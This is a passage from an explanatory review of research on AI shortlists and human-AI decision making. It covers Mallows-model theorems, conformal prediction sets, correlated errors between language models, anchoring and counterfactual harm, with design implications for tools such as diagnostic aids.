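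Theorem 2 concerns only the second comparison. *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory around the first. It defines "counterfactual harm" as the AI undermining a judgement that the person already had right, and gives an algorithm that limits how often the AI's set of candidate answers omits a correct answer the person had proposed. This guarantee needs no assumptions about human behaviour, whereas Theorem 2 depends on a particular formula for it. But the guarantee covers only the AI's set, so a person could still pick a wrong answer from a set that contains the right one.

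Medical trials don't separate how much advice sways people from how good the advice is. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring influence alone. In the study, 528 people chose between job applicants with help from a simulated AI that favoured some races to varying degrees. The applicants were equally qualified, so there was no best one to find. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), participants picked white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no AI or a neutral one. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that they followed the preferences of a moderately biased AI, and that their choices were only slightly less biased than those of a severely biased one. TechRepublic's headline, *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of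 the Time, Research Says*, calls the participants recruiters, but HRD describes them only as US participants.

This is strong evidence that people follow an AI even when its preferences have no merit, but it may exaggerate how much they would follow it elsewhere. When two applicants are equally good, their qualifications give no reason to reject the AI's recommendation, so even a small anchoring weight could decide the choice.

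### Do different agents make the same mistakes?

Two agents can also make the same mistakes without ever seeing each other's answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this for pairs of language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

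But two agents can agree on wrong answers more often than random picking would predict even if they err independently, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Two independent Mallows agents with φ = 1, choosing among four items, pick the same wrong item 51% of the time when both are wrong. At φ = 2, they do so 77% of the time. Much of the overlap that Kim and colleagues found, and its increase with accuracy, could therefore arise without any shared flaw. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, overlapped more even after the researchers allowed for accuracy, which is better evidence of shared flaws. For that reason, a second model from the same company is probably a poor partner.

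There is less evidence on whether people and models make the same errors. Everett and colleagues compared the three diagnoses that physicians gave unaided with the AI's list for the same case. When the AI did not have the physician's answers, its list contained all three in only 3% of the 29 cases sampled. The sample is small, and the comparison is of whole lists instead of errors, but the result fits Zöller and colleagues' finding that physicians and models give different diagnoses.

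When physicians pasted in their answers along with the case, the overlap rose to 48%. The AI had apparently anchored on their answers, despite an instruction, quoted in Everett and colleagues' preprint *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's. Donahue and colleagues' model doesn't include this kind of anchoring, because their algorithm always ranks the items first. But if a tool copied Alice's ranking outright, its shortlist would always include her first choice, and she would do exactly as well as if she had worked alone.

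## What the results imply for designing AI assistance

Although a hospital can't do much about Alice's accuracy, it can decide how many labels the tool it buys shows her, whether the tool should tend to make the same mistakes she does, and how the list appears on her screen. Donahue and colleagues' theorems alone give little guidance on these choices, so most of the practical advice comes from later papers or from inference.

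### How long should the list be?

Theorem 1 guarantees a gain for two equally accurate agents only when the list has two items. Lemma 6 of Song and colleagues covers any list that has at least two items and leaves at least one out, and it requires the agents to agree only on which item is best.

*Benefits to Agentic Heterogeneity in Compositional Decision Making*, which Shahkar, Song and colleagues (including Donahue) submitted to a 2026 conference, proves a similar result for an agent paired with a copy of itself. For example, one run of a language model could shortlist answers and a second run of the same model could pick one. The result requires that the two runs make independent random errors and that their noisy rankings centre on an order that puts the best item first.

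Their proof for the Mallows model shows that the pair's whole gain comes from gaps in the algorithm's list. Let Z_k stand for 1 + q + … + qᵏ⁻¹. The algorithm keeps x1 on a list of k items with probability Z_k / Z_n. If the list always consisted of the k best items, the human would pick x1 from it with probability 1 / Z_k. Multiplying the two gives 1 / Z_n, which is what either agent achieves alone. But the list often has gaps, which raise the human's chance above 1 / Z_k. For example, it might contain x1 and x3 but not x2, and x1 is easier to tell apart from x3 than from x2.

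Neither proof identifies the best length. For five items and φ = 1, one can calculate it:

| Items on the list | Pair picks x1 |
|---|---|
| 1 (algorithm alone) | 63.6% |
| 2 | 68.0% |
| 3 | 66.5% |
| 4 | 64.8% |
| 5 (human alone) | 63.6% |

Noisier agents can do better with longer lists. If the human and the algorithm are both barely better than chance, the best length for n items is roughly √(2(n + 1)) − 1, or about four for ten items. Even then, a list of two achieves about three-quarters of the available gain. Since anchoring also favours short lists, two seems a sensible default for a list of fixed length.

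The right shortlist length also depends on who is choosing. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) simulates two extreme users. One is an expert who recognises the correct label whenever it is on the list, so extra labels do no harm. The other picks from the list at random, so every extra label makes a mistake more likely. Most real users are presumably somewhere in between.

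### Lists that vary in length

Conformal prediction varies the length of the list from case to case. The developer runs a classifier on cases with known answers and records the probability it gives to the correct label in each one. If the list should contain the correct label 90% of the time, the developer chooses a threshold that the correct label reached in about 90% of those cases. For a new case, the list includes every label that reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 15%, the list would contain one label if the classifier gave three labels probabilities of 90%, 6% and 4%, and all three if it gave them 40%, 35% and 25%.

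Raising the 90% target makes the lists longer, so the correct label is missing less often but the choice gets harder. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, therefore search for the target at which people choose most accurately. To search efficiently, they assume that a person who picks the correct label from a list would also have picked it from any shorter list that still contained it. This is true of Alice if her ranking is fixed.

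They tested the method on 2,751 people, who made 194,407 judgments about images. People who had to choose from the list were more accurate than those who could also give a label that was not on it. This is surprising, because only people who can go outside the list can be right when the correct label is missing. Presumably they also went outside it too often when the correct label was there.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) later compared people given restricted choices with the AI working alone. In the experiment, 1,600 people played a game about fighting a wildfire on a map of 100 squares, extinguishing one burning square at each step. An AI scored the burning squares, and the player could choose only from those whose scores were within a certain margin of the best. At a margin of zero, the AI effectively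 made the decision, and at the maximum, the player could choose any burning square.

Players' average reward, which falls with every square that catches fire, was highest with a margin of around a tenth of the maximum. It was then 29.65% higher than that of people playing unaided and 2.31% higher than the AI's. Picking the best of dozens of margins after the fact slightly overstates the gains, but players outscored the AI with several of the margins.

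This is complementarity in a task where the AI was far better than people. The three-item model rules that out for a fixed list of two, but here the list's length varied, which may explain the result. Suppose there are three labels and Alice is right 66.5% of the time. The tool is always right in 80% of cases and only as accurate as she is in the other 20%.

| What Alice sees | Correct |
|---|---|
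| The tool's first choice in every case | 93.3% |
| Two labels in every case | 72.3% |
| One label in the easy cases, two in the hard ones | 93.9% |

If the tool always shows two labels, Alice gets many easy cases wrong that the tool alone would have gotten right. If the length of the list varies, she has a choice only where she is as good as the tool. As in the wildfire game, she then does slightly better than the tool alone and much better than she would unaided. This requires the tool's confidence to distinguish easy cases from hard ones. The explanation is also an inference, because Straitouri and colleagues did not test lists of fixed length.

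### The cost of restricting choice

Even a list that helps on average can lead someone to a wrong answer when they would have been right without it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies this kind of harm. With three labels, a list of two and φ = 1, the list causes Alice to make such a mistake 6.0% of the time and prevents a mistake 8.8% of the time, which gives the net gain of 2.8 points seen earlier.

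Their method lets a designer limit how often such harm occurs, but they found a trade-off between limiting harm and improving accuracy. A music app probably doesn't need such a limit. A hospital might reasonably accept a smaller average gain in accuracy so that the tool less often removes a correct diagnosis the doctor would have made.

Some mistakes are also worse than others, but a list designed only to contain the correct answer doesn't reflect this. *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) instead looks for the lists and the decision rule that together minimise expected loss in the worst case that the list's guarantee allows.

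### Should the algorithm think like its user?

A tool that ranks options differently from its user can help her more than one that ranks them the same way. Song and colleagues give a simple example. Alice is choosing among three routes and truly prefers x1, then x2, then x3. She ranks them correctly 90% of the time and mistakenly puts x2 first the other 10%. If a navigation app always shows her x1 and x3, she picks the best route every time, because she never confuses those two. An app that ranked the routes by her true preferences would show x1 and x2, and she would still be right only 90% of the time.

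The example works just as well if the app wrongly ranks x3 first, as long as x1 comes second. So a shortlist can help even when the app's single recommendation would have been wrong. In a similar example from Shahkar and colleagues, one agent is right 90% of the time on its own and sometimes puts x3 first, while the other is right 80% of the time and sometimes puts x2 first. If the first makes a list of two and the second chooses from it, they are always right. Pairing either agent with a copy of itself doesn't improve its accuracy here.

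Both papers prove a more general result about two agents whose rankings centre on the same order. Swapping two wrong answers in the order of the agent that makes the list helps the pair find x1 more often, while swapping x1 with a wrong answer makes them find it less often. For example, if x2 and x3 are swapped, x1 appears more often beside x3, which the human finds easier to reject than x2.

The effect can be large. In this table there are three labels, the list has two, φ = 1 for both agents, and Alice's rankings centre on the true order:

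| Order on which the tool's rankings centre | Tool alone | Tool and Alice |
|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| x1, x3, x2 | 66.5% | 74.0% |
| x3, x1, x2 | 24.5% | 62.7% |
| x2, x1, x3 | 24.5% | 56.2% |

The tool in the second row is no more accurate than the one in the first, but it improves Alice's result by 7.5 points instead of 2.8. She does worse with either of the tools in the last two rows than she does alone, though the third lowers her result less because she can usually spot its most common mistake.

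Different mistakes can help even when both agents are usually wrong. If the tool's rankings centre on x3, x1, x2 and Alice's on x2, x1, x3, each is right only 24.5% of the time alone, but together they are right 51.1% of the time. If both centre on x2, x1, x3, together they are still right only 24.5% of the time. Shahkar and colleagues prove that, under the Mallows model with a two-item list, the pair always does better together than either agent does alone if each wrongly favours one item over x1 and the two favour different items.

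The result is hard to use for designing a new tool. The best possible tool would put x1 first and all the other items in reverse order, but a designer who knew that order would not need Alice. The result is more useful for choosing between existing tools. If two are equally accurate, the one whose mistakes are less like the user's is probably the better choice. A hospital would have to compare doctors' errors with each tool's errors on past cases to find it, because accuracy scores alone would not show the difference.

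The argument also depends on only one answer being valuable. Song and colleagues show that if x2 is nearly as good as x1, a tool that pushes x2 down the list can make the user worse off. So ranking the wrong answers differently from the user can help more in a diagnostic tool than in a restaurant app. Pushing x2 down the list can also make users worse off if they are very inaccurate.

### One tool for many users

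Most tools serve people who want different things. Song and colleagues show that the tool that maximises users' total benefit has no randomness in its rankings, but it may serve a minority poorly. If 99% of users share one set of preferences and 1% have the opposite, that tool ranks items by the majority's preferences, and the minority may do worse than they would unaided. Some randomness can help because the minority's favourite then appears occasionally, and the majority can usually ignore it.

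If people value only their single favourite, a simpler solution is for the tool to list every item that is somebody's favourite and drop the others. This helps everyone as long as there is something to drop.

Song and colleagues also simulated restaurant menus using about 5,000 people's sushi rankings. The menu offered three of five kinds, and the simulated diners made random errors in choosing. Once diners were accurate enough, further accuracy reduced the share who benefited from any one menu, since people who know what they want have less to gain from someone else's shortlist.

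### A test on language models

Shahkar and colleagues tested their theory on six open models, including versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3.5. They used MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions have four options each. One model kept its three most probable answers and another chose from them.

Most pairs did worse than their better model alone. In the pairs that gained, the two models tended to have similar accuracy and the more accurate one tended to do the choosing, which fits Donahue and colleagues' results on unequal agents. Pairing two different models also rarely beat pairing the better model with itself.

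The type of disagreement mattered roughly as the theory predicts. On questions where two models had a similar chance of being right, pairs tended to gain when both ranked the correct answer first or when they favoured different wrong answers, and to lose when both favoured the same wrong answer.

Pairing a model with itself raised accuracy in about three-quarters of the combinations of model and subject, but always by less than one percentage point. A gain that small would rarely justify running a model twice.

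The researchers calculated the results for shortened lists from each model's probabilities for the four original options, without testing the models on the shortened lists. They assumed that removing one option would leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. They acknowledge that this is almost certainly wrong, since small changes to a question can alter a model's answers.

The models are also weak by current standards. Shahkar and colleagues chose them partly because they still made enough mistakes on MMLU to leave room for improvement. The test is reasonable evidence that the kind of disagreement matters, but it gives little indication of how much today's best models would gain from working in pairs.

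### How should the list look?

If people anchor on the algorithm's order, the tool should probably hide that order, perhaps by shuffling the list. Donahue and colleagues do not prove that this would work. Song and colleagues assume an unordered list in their model, but they concede that its order almost certainly influences people in practice.

Shuffling could make the pair less accurate. Suppose there are three labels, φ = 1, and Alice gives the displayed order an anchoring weight of 0.5. With the tool's own order, the pair is right 62.4% of the time. If she gives the same weight to a shuffled order (and treats the missing label as last), accuracy falls to 57.6%, because a random order contains no information about the right label. If shuffling halves the weight to 0.25, the pair reaches 64.0%, which is still worse than Alice alone. Shuffling is only worthwhile if it makes people pay much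 less attention to the order.

Showing the shortlist without a ranking may work better. The wildfire game showed the available squares in their places on the map and faded the others, so players could not tell which square the AI ranked first. Players using this display beat the AI, but Straitouri and colleagues varied only the number of available squares, so we can't tell from the experiment whether hiding the ranking contributed.

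Another way to keep Alice's judgment independent is to ask for it before she sees the list. Tests of this with ordinary advice were not encouraging. The veterinary radiologists who diagnosed first hardly ever changed their answers, and the physicians who answered before seeing GPT-4's analysis did no better than those who saw it first.

If the shortlist were compulsory, as in Theorem 1, and Alice ranked the labels before the system removed those the tool left out, she could neither ignore the tool nor anchor on its list. The trials of ordinary advice did not test this. Alice would have to rank every label, and she could not change her mind after seeing a diagnosis on the tool's list that she had overlooked. Catching such oversights may be one of the main benefits of having a tool.

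### Who should choose, and what counts as better?

Where the tool is more accurate than Alice, she could list two possible diagnoses and let the tool pick one. But a much more accurate tool would still do better alone, so reversing the roles does not solve the problem. Varying the length of the list seems more promising, because Alice then has a real choice only when the tool's confidence is low. There may also be good reasons to keep a doctor responsible for the final decision even if some accuracy is lost, but the theory does not support assuming that none is lost.

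A more accurate tool can also have unwelcome effects on people other than its user. Donahue, Immorlica and Lucier study a firm that sees a ranking of job candidates and knows which ones already have jobs. Employed candidates are more likely to be good but less likely to accept an offer. Unlike Alice, the firm can choose anyone in the ranking. In the main version of the model, with one outstanding candidate, the firm looks for the highest-ranked candidate of its preferred type, employed or unemployed, but searches only down to a certain rank.

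As the ranking becomes more accurate, the firm always benefits on average, and it searches less far down the list because the outstanding candidate is more likely to be near the top. A firm that prefers unemployed candidates therefore chooses employed ones more often. This could be good for employed people who want a competing offer, but it leaves fewer interviews for people without a job.

A more accurate ranking can also make the firm choose the top-ranked candidate less often. The outstanding candidate is more likely to be employed, so a better ranking puts an employed person first more often. A firm that prefers unemployed candidates may then skip to the next one. If the ranking company judged its tool by clicks on the first result, it could wrongly conclude that the tool had got worse.
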